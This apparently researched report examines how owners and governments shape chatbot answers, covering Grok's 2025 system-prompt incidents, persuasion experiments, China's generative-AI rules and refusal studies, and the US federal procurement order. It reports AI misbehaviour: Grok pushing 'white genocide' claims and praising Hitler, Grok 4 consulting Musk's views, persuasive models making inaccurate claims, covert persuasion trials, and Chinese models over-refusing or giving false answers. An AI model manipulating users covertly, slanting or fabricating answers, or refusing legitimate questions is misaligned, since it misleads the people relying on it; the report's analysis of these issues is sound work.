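Outsiders have more evidence for judging whether Grok's answers are slanted than they have for Google's, where they can examine little besides the answers. Elon Musk comments publicly on Grok's replies, and his company xAI has published some of the instructions it gives the model. xAI also built Grok into X, Musk's social network, where users can tag it in a thread and everyone can read the reply. People noticed within hours when its replies went badly wrong in 2025.

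### What happened in 2025

In the early hours of 14 May 2025, somebody changed Grok's system prompt, the text an operator places before every conversation and that users normally do not see. For several hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa regardless of what people asked. In one example from 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), a baseball podcast had asked for a player's statistics.

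xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that told Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". It admitted that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports. The company promised stricter checks and, according to IT-Online, began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Its statement did not say what had happened to the people responsible, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted. Grok also questioned the Holocaust's death toll around this time, and xAI did not at first clarify whether the same change was to blame.

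In a similar case in February, users had found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The programmer Simon Willison quotes xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, who said an employee had made the change without asking anyone. xAI had now given the same kind of explanation twice in three months. Even if both accounts are true, they mean that one employee could change what Grok told everyone on X.

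Over the 4 July weekend, xAI updated its published instructions for Grok, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI also told Grok to assume that some media information is biased (Fortune, 2025). Grok soon told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

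On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed a new directive the same day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). In its apology, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed "a code path upstream of the @grok bot", meaning software that runs before the model writes anything. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* explains that an update, active for 16 hours, had restored old code that made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, so it picked up the views of the people it was replying to.

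Willison checked this explanation against the prompts that xAI had published. One of the lines xAI blamed, which described Grok as not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, appeared nowhere in the published history. So two months after promising openness, xAI had been using instructions that the public could not see.

That month, users who read the new Grok 4 model's reasoning on contentious subjects saw it looking up its owner's opinions. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* describes a question about US immigration policy where Grok's reasoning included "Searching for Elon Musk views on US immigration". A question about the best type of mango led to no such search. No published instruction directed Grok to do this. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that when someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no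 opinions but, knowing that xAI had made it, searched for what the company or Musk had said. xAI added an instruction for Grok to rely on its own analysis. If xAI's account is right, an owner's opinions can influence a model's answers without anyone ordering it.

### Five points of control

An owner can influence a chatbot's answers at five points. The owner can choose the training data and then fine-tune the model, which means training it further to favor the kinds of answers the company prefers. The owner can also write the system prompt, which applies to every conversation. If the chatbot searches before it answers, the owner can decide which sources it searches and relies on. Finally, a filter can block or change an answer after the model has written it. Governments can influence answers at the same points, as China and the United States do in very different ways.

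| Point of control | What outsiders can see | Grok episode |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Almost nothing | None confirmed |
| Fine-tuning | Changes between versions, but not their cause | Possibly Grok 4's searches for Musk's views |
| System prompt | The full text, if the company publishes all of it | February, May and July 2025 |
| Retrieved sources | Links and sometimes the searches, but not the rules behind them | February 2025 (sources to ignore), July 2025 (users' posts) |
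| Output filters | Refusals, and harmful content that gets through | Sexualised images, around New Year 2026 |

A company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes and see the effect at once, which makes it the obvious tool for an owner who wants to change a chatbot's answers quickly. However, Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts. An instruction to be less politically correct may therefore produce answers that nobody at the company wanted.

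The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the newspaper's reporters tested the effect of the prompt alone. They put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok under the various system prompts that xAI had used over time. By 11 July xAI's updates had moved the answers to more than half of the questions to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The test shows that the prompt affected Grok's answers but did not give xAI fine control over them. It cannot show what the company changed in training.

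Fine-tuning has a deeper effect on a model's answers and is much harder to see. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) found that 18 language models preferred the Democratic nominee in a simulated US presidential vote, and that the preference was stronger in models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Such a leaning can be an unintended side effect of the answers that a company rewards. A model is therefore not necessarily neutral before its owner interferes, and Musk's complaint that chatbots lean left has some basis.

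Sources are easier to audit because chatbots often link to them. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested six developers' chatbots, including Grok 4.3, with 15 ordinary and five adversarial questions about voting for each state, and recorded what kinds of sources they cited. Miyazaki and Hall's study of voting advice in Japan collected 36,300 responses to invented voter profiles and included a version of Grok restricted to the web. Varying the sources like this is a good way to learn what they contribute, but outsiders can do it only when a company offers the option.

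Later versions of Grok may be less slanted. The company Vetto had a model play the user in 54 long political conversations, and a panel of four other models judged the chatbots' neutrality. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the time, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 57% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 34%. The benchmark is Vetto's own, and the company warns that its judges may have political biases. An average over 54 scenarios could also miss a slant on the few subjects an owner cares about most.

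### What Musk did and what others infer

In the best-documented case of Musk's influence, a small one, a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk objected and said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's answer then changed to "low fertility rates", a concern Musk has long promoted, as Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts. The public has not seen the order that went to the engineers, but Musk said he would fix the answer before it changed, which comes close to admitting that he caused the change.

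According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*, Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and has said he wants to train it on "politically incorrect facts". The July instructions are in line with both remarks.

The May incident is different. Suspicion fell on Musk because he had helped to spread the "white genocide" claim, but xAI has not named the person who changed the prompt. An employee who shared his views or hoped to please him would have had the same motive. The outcome was also crude enough to embarrass the company. It is therefore reasonable to say that Musk created the conditions for the incident, but unproven that he ordered it.

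There is also no evidence that Musk wanted Grok to praise Hitler. Mitra and colleagues note that the antisemitic replies came a few months after he caused controversy by making gestures that looked like Nazi salutes at Trump's inauguration. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't establish one, and the July instructions explain the replies better. Mitra and colleagues include both Grok incidents among their "instances of attempted capture". That description fits the "fix that by morning" episode much better than the antisemitic replies, a failure the company reversed within a day.

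xAI advertises Grok as politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking", so users who believe that claim have no reason to correct for Musk's opinions. This makes the comparison with a newspaper owner's editorial line an especially poor defence of his influence on Grok's answers.

### Grokipedia and the image scandal

On 27 October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes and edits, as a rival to Wikipedia. It began with about 885,000 articles and had more than six million by August 2026. An encyclopedia gives an owner influence beyond his own chatbot, because other companies' systems can retrieve and cite its pages.

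*What did Elon change?* (2025) compares almost all of Grokipedia's launch articles (883,858) with Wikipedia's. It cites press checks that found editorial slants resembling Musk's views. It also cites Taha Yasseri's review of the 1,800 most-edited Wikipedia articles that had a Grokipedia counterpart, which found Grokipedia highly derivative of Wikipedia. Both findings can be true, since an owner who wants to change what people read about a few contested subjects can leave other articles alone.

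Readers can suggest corrections to Grokipedia, which Grok is supposed to accept or reject. At first it usually decided within minutes. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) examined 225,496 suggested edits on 34,519 pages and found no decisions after late April 2026. About 13,000 suggestions were waiting. None of about 480 articles with archived copies from before and after 24 April had changed. The public log was the main evidence of how Grok edited the encyclopedia, but after a mass rewrite in March, many accepted edits in it were relabelled as rejected, even though the articles often still contained them.

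Grok resumed work on the suggestions at the end of September, according to the Turkish report *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (CHIP Online, 2026). In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) still found many errors in November, but thought the AI was good at finding obscure facts that Wikipedia's volunteers miss.

Grokipedia's reach is modest. DiResta and Robertson cite estimates of 6.7 million visits in June 2026 and roughly 356,000 citations in AI systems, most often ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million such citations, so Grokipedia had only 1.4% as many, but that is enough for Grokipedia's errors or slant to appear in other companies' AI answers.

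The largest Grok scandal since then, which had little to do with political opinion, came around New Year 2026, when people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. According to Masnick and Bode, who write critically about technology companies on the blog Techdirt, Musk joined in by having Grok put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini, and called the result "perfect". He later warned that people who misused Grok would "suffer consequences". The police have arrested several users, and people have sued the company, which itself sued a user in July 2026. The episode concerns the last point of control, the owner's power to decide what a filter blocks, and suggests that Musk was slow to treat the missing filter as a fault.

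### How much a ranking or a conversation can change minds

The cases above show that people at xAI changed Grok's answers on purpose, but not that the answers changed any reader's mind. In experiments published in 2015, Epstein and Robertson tested whether search engines could influence voters by having undecided voters read about candidates on a mock search engine and varying the order of the results. Participants moved towards the candidate whose favourable pages came first, and many did not notice the bias. But participants used one search engine for one sitting, whereas voters in a real campaign hear from many other sources. Some were also Americans reading about an Australian election.

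A chatbot can do more to persuade people than a search ranking can, because it can respond to their objections. In the largest test so far, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a language model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The study covered 19 models and 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

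In the average condition, a conversation moved people by 9.4 points compared with a control group. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The researchers estimated that combining the best model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed.

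These effects are large for political persuasion, which usually achieves very little. But nine minutes is a long time to discuss one policy, the participants were paid crowd workers, and a move from 40 to 49 on an agreement scale may not change anyone's vote.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested which methods make a model more persuasive:

- **Scale.** Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points.
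- **Training after the main run.** Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this respect were 3.5 points apart. With a second model choosing the most persuasive of several replies, a small open model that can run on a laptop went from about 6 points to 9, as good as an earlier GPT-4o.
- **Personal data.** Telling the model about the user's attitudes, age, party and so on added 0.43 points on average, and no method of doing so added more than one point.
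- **Information.** Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, more than any other rhetorical strategy.

The more checkable claims a model made, the more it persuaded people, and the less accurate the claims tended to be. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, 29.7% of all claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

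In the experiment, telling one model to fabricate information made it less accurate but no more persuasive, which suggests that falsehoods don't persuade better than facts. The inaccuracy of more persuasive chatbots seems to be a by-product of making so many claims. An owner who asks only for a more persuasive chatbot may therefore get a less truthful one.

Later work suggests that most of the effect fades. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including professional canvassers who raise money for Save the Children. When participants were contacted again in September 2026, about 14% of the AI's effect remained, at least as large a share as remained of the humans' effect. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

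### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

All these experiments put people into a conversation designed to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) came closer to the situation critics fear, in which someone uses a chatbot for ordinary purposes and its owner has secretly instructed it to favor one side.

Researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For one group, the chatbot argued against the person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups kept the unmodified chatbot, but one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation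 about basic income at the end. All participants earned money for holding at least ten conversations a week.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted 21% of people, while the hidden arguments would have shifted about 1%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

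The main reason is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had met an argument about basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the service for everyone, and by the end the share had reached 60%. If the whole effect fell on those people, they moved by an average of 0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations, still only about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Passing remarks evidently persuade much less than a sustained argument, even when people encounter them.

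Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of political persuasion by chatbots, since a chatbot cannot force its users into a political argument. Users may also notice when a chatbot keeps raising a subject unprompted, as Grok did in May 2025. The conclusion is well supported for basic income, which they chose partly because it comes up more naturally than abortion or immigration.

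It is weaker where users raise the subject themselves. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (McQue, 2026) cites a Pew survey which found that about half of American adults use chatbots, and that 42% of those users search for information with them. McQue also reports that chatbots have been getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. The hidden persuader in the experiment had to wait for a relevant conversation, but someone who asks a chatbot whom to vote for has already started one. The answer could be as focused as the experiment's open conversation and as covert as its hidden arguments, and neither treatment measures the effect of such an answer.

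### Mitra's warning

Mitra asks readers to imagine that every search result and digital assistant reply was presented in the way most likely to change their political views or what they buy. In *Open, to What End?*, Neophytou and Mitra (2026) draw on this fear and research on search rankings to argue that companies and authoritarian governments could manipulate public opinion, so people need search engines they can inspect and change.

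The experiments support only part of the warning. Chatbots can change political opinions, and some of the change lasts at least a month. But tailoring messages to the individual, which is central to Mitra's account, added almost nothing in the British study. That study drew its personal data from a few questionnaire answers, however, whereas a search company may hold years of someone's queries. The finding that chatbots rarely have an opportunity for hidden persuasion may not apply to shopping either, because people who ask which laptop to buy have raised the subject themselves. The fundraising study is the closest to consumer choice, and its effect disappeared within months.

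Influencing one percent of voters would be enough to decide a close election. The effect estimated by Velez and colleagues could be anywhere from about −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the estimate neither establishes an influence of that size nor rules it out. Rival chatbots with different slants might cancel out one another's influence, or people might each choose the one that agrees with them. An experiment that gives everyone the same chatbot cannot show which would happen.

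Laboratory experiments also don't measure long-term effects. Eight weeks is long for an experiment, but an owner can steer a chatbot for years, and people may come to rely on it for facts they once looked up elsewhere. Velez and colleagues saw no sign that the hidden effect grew from week to week, but they measured opinions on one policy, not whether people had come to trust different newspapers or believe different things about the world. Companies could already test this privately with long trials that vary the slant of answers to real users' questions, but for the public to find out, a company would have to let outsiders publish the results.

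## Chinese and US government rules on what AI models may say

Elon Musk can change Grok's answers because he controls the company that makes it. A government that wants to influence a chatbot usually has to work through a company it does not own. The government can bar the company from operating unless the company follows certain rules, as China does, or refuse to buy from it, as the United States has begun to do. Mitra and colleagues treat both as attempts at authoritarian capture, like earlier regimes' efforts to manipulate the media.

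### How a chatbot gets permission to launch in China

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), leaves most censorship to companies and punishes those that do it badly. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes how the government extended this system to AI with its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, a company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithms with the CAC before launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had done so, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia.

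The details of the assessment come from TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). TC260 is the national committee for cybersecurity standards, and its document lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight violations of core socialist values, which include inciting subversion or separatism and harming the image of the state, but also promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred or pornography
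- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, gender or age
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and breaches of privacy
- two failures of accuracy and reliability, which matter for services such as medical advice

Much of this would look ordinary in a European law. The political control is mostly in the group on socialist values, which is worded broadly enough to cover almost any criticism of the government.

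A company may not train on a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", or on information that China already blocks. It must check at least 4,000 pieces of training data by hand and find at least 96% of them clean. It also needs a list of about 10,000 keywords, which it should update every week. The rules cover training data, fine-tuning and filters, three of the points at which an owner can influence a chatbot.

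The company then tests the finished model with questions of its own.

| Test | Size of question bank | Questions drawn | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers safe? | At least 2,000, covering all 31 risks | At least 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Does the model refuse what it should? | At least 500, on socialist values and discrimination | At least 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
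| Does the model answer what it should? | At least 500, on subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs" | At least 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

The last test prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse everything political. The model must refuse some questions, but it must also discuss China's political system, in answers that do not harm the image of the state. Readers are less likely to notice a slanted answer than a refusal.

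The pass marks also encourage companies to make their models refuse more often than required. In a test of 300 questions, a model must refuse at least 285. If it refuses such questions 95% of the time on average, it will fail more than four tests in ten by chance. At 97%, it will fail about one in fifty. But there is also a limit on needless refusals, so a company has to train its model to distinguish quite precisely between questions it should refuse and questions it should answer.

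The company may carry out the assessment itself or hire someone to do it. If it does the work itself, its legal representative, the manager in charge of the assessment and the person responsible for its legality must all sign the report, which the company submits to the authorities when it files. The CAC also does its own checks. Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment account of CAC teams that audited models for appropriate answers to politically sensitive questions. After a campaign in 2025, the CAC reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that the company 360 had become better at blocking politically sensitive content. This is good evidence for the second premise of Claim B, since the regulator links the companies' changes to its pressure.

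A national standard, State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025. It keeps the same pass marks but moves the question banks and refusal tests into an appendix of reference methods. The question banks must now cover every language a service supports. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the standard. It is formally a recommended standard, but its introduction states that it supports filing and registration, so a company that ignores it risks not being allowed to launch. The editors of its English translation doubt that the government can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

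The 2024 document covers services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. It does not cover Chinese models offered only abroad, so Mitra and colleagues overstate its scope when they describe it as binding on all Chinese generative models. However, a company may well train one model for both markets.

### The same questions put to Chinese and other models

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They drew the questions from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. The models dated from 2023 and early 2025.

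Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten newer models with a more controlled design. They changed only the place in each request, so that the same activity concerned China, a foreign democracy or a fictional country. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked refusals on a much wider range of subjects from July to September 2025. The table shows how often the models refused.

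| Subject | Model | Language | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese politics (Pan and Xu) | Baichuan | Chinese | 60% |
| | DeepSeek | Chinese | 36% |
| | Baidu's Ernie Bot | Chinese | 32% |
| | ChatGLM | Chinese | 10% |
| | Five American models | Chinese | 0% to 2.8% |
| Political activity in China (Liu and colleagues) | DeepSeek | English | 90.3% |
| | Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max | English | 70.8% |
| The same activity abroad (Liu and colleagues) | DeepSeek | English | 11.1% |
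| | Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max | English | 12.5% |
| Social issues in general (*Longitudinal Monitoring*) | DeepSeek | Chinese | 2.7% |
| | DeepSeek | English | 2.5% |

DeepSeek's refusal rate ranges from under 3% to over 90% depending on the subject. On social issues in general, it refused less often than OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which refused 3.9% of the time. Studies that use a broad mix of questions will therefore find much less censorship than studies limited to subjects China censors.

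Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI models follow a pattern found in research on Chinese social media, where censors tolerate a fair amount of criticism but suppress posts that could bring people together. Chinese models similarly refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the proposed gathering was peaceful and supported the government. But they also refused some criticism that called for no action, although they could distinguish it from calls to organise. A likely reason is that companies risk punishment for what their models let through and lose less by being too cautious.

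Besides refusing questions, some Chinese models give false answers. When Pan and Xu asked about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, one Chinese model described him as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models, though two other Chinese models, Baichuan and ChatGLM, did no worse than the American ones. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models on 24 political issues and found that DeepSeek consistently supported the Chinese government, while the others mostly took the opposite position.

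### Is regulation the cause?

Pan and Xu tested whether Chinese models refuse more because they learned from censored Chinese text or because their developers had less money and skill. If training text were the main cause, a model should refuse far more in Chinese than in English. All the models did refuse more in Chinese, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. If weak technology were the cause, Chinese models should also do badly on harmless questions, but their gap with American models shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study that came out before the Interim Measures took effect, refused least.

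This makes regulation the most likely main cause. But Pan and Xu caution that their comparison cannot prove it, and one early model is weak evidence for a before-and-after effect. Liu and colleagues found that the overall gap between Chinese and American models depended on which models they included. The difference between requests about China and otherwise identical requests about other countries is harder to explain away.

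Chinese censorship also affects American models, even though the rules do not apply to them. In a 2025 study that Lantern summarises, seven American models gave more neutral and less opinionated answers to prompts in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, than to the same prompts in Traditional Chinese. Censored text on the Chinese web probably explains much of this. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models from six companies (Fortune, 2026). Researchers in Australia asked the models about countries with strict and relaxed speech laws. American models sometimes applied an authoritarian country's restrictions to users outside it, which the board calls "censorship-by-proxy".

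### Running Chinese models outside China

Several Chinese companies release their models' weights, or parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. The copy keeps any censorship the model learned in training but does not include filters that the company runs in its own service.

Some censorship is built into the models, and some is added by the providers' services. Liu and colleagues found that openly released models also treat requests about China differently from requests about other countries, so downloading a model does not remove the difference. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models help with influence campaigns, attributes some of the censorship it found to the providers' services rather than to the models. It also found that for ten of 19 models, willingness to handle claims critical of China was less than ten points lower than for harmless claims.

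People outside China can also modify the weights. The released version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B refused to describe what young Chinese people think of their political system, but in *Refusal Steering* (2025) a modified copy gave a balanced answer, because the information was still in the model. Users of closed chatbots such as Grok can't do this. But most people will use whatever version a website or app gives them, and may not know that a Chinese company made the underlying model.

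### The American order

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. It argues that developers have trained models to put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) above accuracy, and cites three examples. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. Another refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for people of other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" anyone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

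The complaint has some basis. Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people in February 2024 after historical errors of this kind, and Potter and colleagues found a preference for the Democratic candidate in 18 models. A government is also entitled to want the tools it buys to be accurate, and the order acknowledges that the government should hesitate to regulate models sold to other customers.

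The order sets two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool. Its developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

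The order makes an important exception for judgments that users can see. A company can comply by disclosing its system prompt or similar documents, and the order tells officials to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. Disclosure is a sensible answer to hidden slant, and would have revealed the unpublished instructions that xAI gave Grok in July 2025.

Critics object to what the order counts as ideology. Its definition of DEI includes unconscious bias, systemic racism and "transgenderism", and it names no conservative idea as a dogma. A developer could reasonably conclude that a model that treats systemic racism as real is riskier to sell than one that denies it. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) argues that because people dispute what counts as bias or truth, the order lets the government use federal contracts to discipline developers whose models support progressive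 goals. Brookings contrasts the order with President Biden's earlier one, which treated discrimination by AI systems as a harm for the government to prevent. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump encouraging "all American companies", including those that sell nothing to the government, to reject "poisonous Marxism" in technology.

### From the order to contracts

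The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into instructions for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It restates both principles but drops the mention of DEI, leaving only "ideological dogmas". Agencies must ask a vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. They may also ask for system prompts, bias tests, and details of any changes made to satisfy a foreign government, which could expose the effects of rules like China's.

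OMB sets no pass mark and supplies no test questions. This leaves room for different products, but vendors cannot be sure they have complied, and agencies can interpret the principles as strictly or loosely as they like. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the vendor then pays for removing the model.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, went further in a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The clause again named DEI and would let the government assess a system and suspend it until any problems are fixed to the government's satisfaction, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026). After industry objected, the GSA issued a revised draft in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026)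 reports that this version capped vendors' liability for removal costs and gave them notice and a chance to correct violations. But it was stricter on bias, requiring contractors to ensure that a model complies, where the March draft had asked only for "commercial efforts", according to the law firm Jenner & Block.

The clause was still a proposal then. On 20 October the Pentagon sent its purchasing officials contract templates based on the two principles. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that compliance is mandatory but that each part of the department can adapt the wording. OMB had exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them where possible.

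### Has the order changed any model?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have shown that the order changed a model's answers. *Longitudinal Monitoring* found that GPT-5 refused 1.2% of requests and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%, but this is weak evidence that the order had an effect. These are different models, and OpenAI released GPT-5 two weeks after Trump signed the order, too soon for the order to have much influence on its training. Refusals are also a poor measure of neutrality. A proper test would put the same political questions to the public and government versions of a model before and after a contract took effect, but the public cannot see the government versions.

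So far, the order has mostly produced paperwork. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, points out that vendors evaluate their own models and receive users' complaints, and that agencies need to amend existing contracts only where practicable. She also doubts that language models can establish what is true, which is less convincing now that they can search for sources and write proofs that a computer can check. But vendors that evaluate their own models would have a conflict of interest even if the models were perfectly capable.

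Grok is a test of whether the administration applies the order evenly. Hickok's organisation and others told OMB that Grok broke the order, citing its remarks about "white genocide" and the Holocaust. As of March 2026 the administration had taken no action and was expanding Grok's use, including on a Pentagon platform open to more than three million people. Even if, as a defender could reply, the remarks came before the order and xAI has since corrected them, the administration seems unlikely to have been as patient with a model that made comparable mistakes in the opposite political direction.

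### Comparing the two systems

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China | Language models that federal agencies buy |
| Legal force | Binding measures, plus a standard that helps regulators judge filings | An order and guidance that bind agencies, and contracts that bind vendors |
| Transparency | The public can read the risks and pass marks, but not companies' questions or results | The public can read the principles, but not most of what vendors submit |
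| Courts | Companies can challenge penalties on paper, but judges answer to the Communist Party | Companies can sue, and independent judges sometimes rule against the government |
| Cost of refusing | Losing the right to serve the mainland public | Losing federal customers, and possibly more |

China is more explicit about its tests than the United States, which gives Chinese companies some certainty about what will pass. This doesn't make the rules easier to challenge, because outsiders can't see what a company put in its question banks or why the regulator rejected a model. In the United States, the main secrecy is in procurement. Agencies receive documents that could show how a vendor steers its model, but they have no general duty to publish them.

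A company that refused the American terms would lose almost no immediate income. Hickok reports that xAI charged agencies $0.42 each for Grok over 18 months, and that OpenAI's contract cost $1. But these prices suggest that companies want later contracts and influence in government, and an administration can also pressure a company in other ways.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, in a dispute unrelated to search. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the GSA removed it from its contract programmes (Venable, *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*, 2026). A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon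 case*, October 2026). A federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026).

An American firm can therefore refuse and still sell to everyone else, but it may lose far more than the value of the contract. The courts do constrain the government, but they are slow and divided. A company that had watched this happen might adjust its model's politics without being asked, and then there would be no order for a researcher to find.

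### Does "authoritarian capture" describe both?

The phrase means that a government has captured a platform and that its practices are authoritarian. The authoritarian practices that Sania and colleagues list are information control, coercion, weakened accountability, safeguards that exist only for show, preemptive repression, and rules that exclude particular groups.

China's rules fit both words. The state decides which services may launch, limits their political answers and can close them, and no independent court or press can hold it to account. The refusal to help organise even a peaceful rally in support of the government is close to repression in advance, since it prevents people from gathering before anyone has done anything wrong. "Control" might be a better word than "capture", though, because "capture" suggests that someone took over a platform that used to be independent. China's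 internet companies worked under censorship long before chatbots, and several helped write the new standard.

The American case fits much less well. It does not amount to capture, because the order does not govern what a chatbot tells the public, it lets a company disclose a slant instead of removing it, and no one has shown that any answer changed. Some of the practices on the list are still present. Officials do not apply the neutrality rule to Grok, which makes it look like a safeguard for show, and the punishment of Anthropic was coercive, at least according to the California court. Mitra and colleagues write of "attempted" capture, which is easier to defend, but they make a purchasing policy look like a licensing system by putting the order next to China's rules.

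OMB's guidance lapses in December 2027 unless its director extends it. But contract terms can outlast the politics behind them, and because OMB's terms don't specify a particular dogma, a later administration could use them against ideas that this one favours.

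## The Open Web Index

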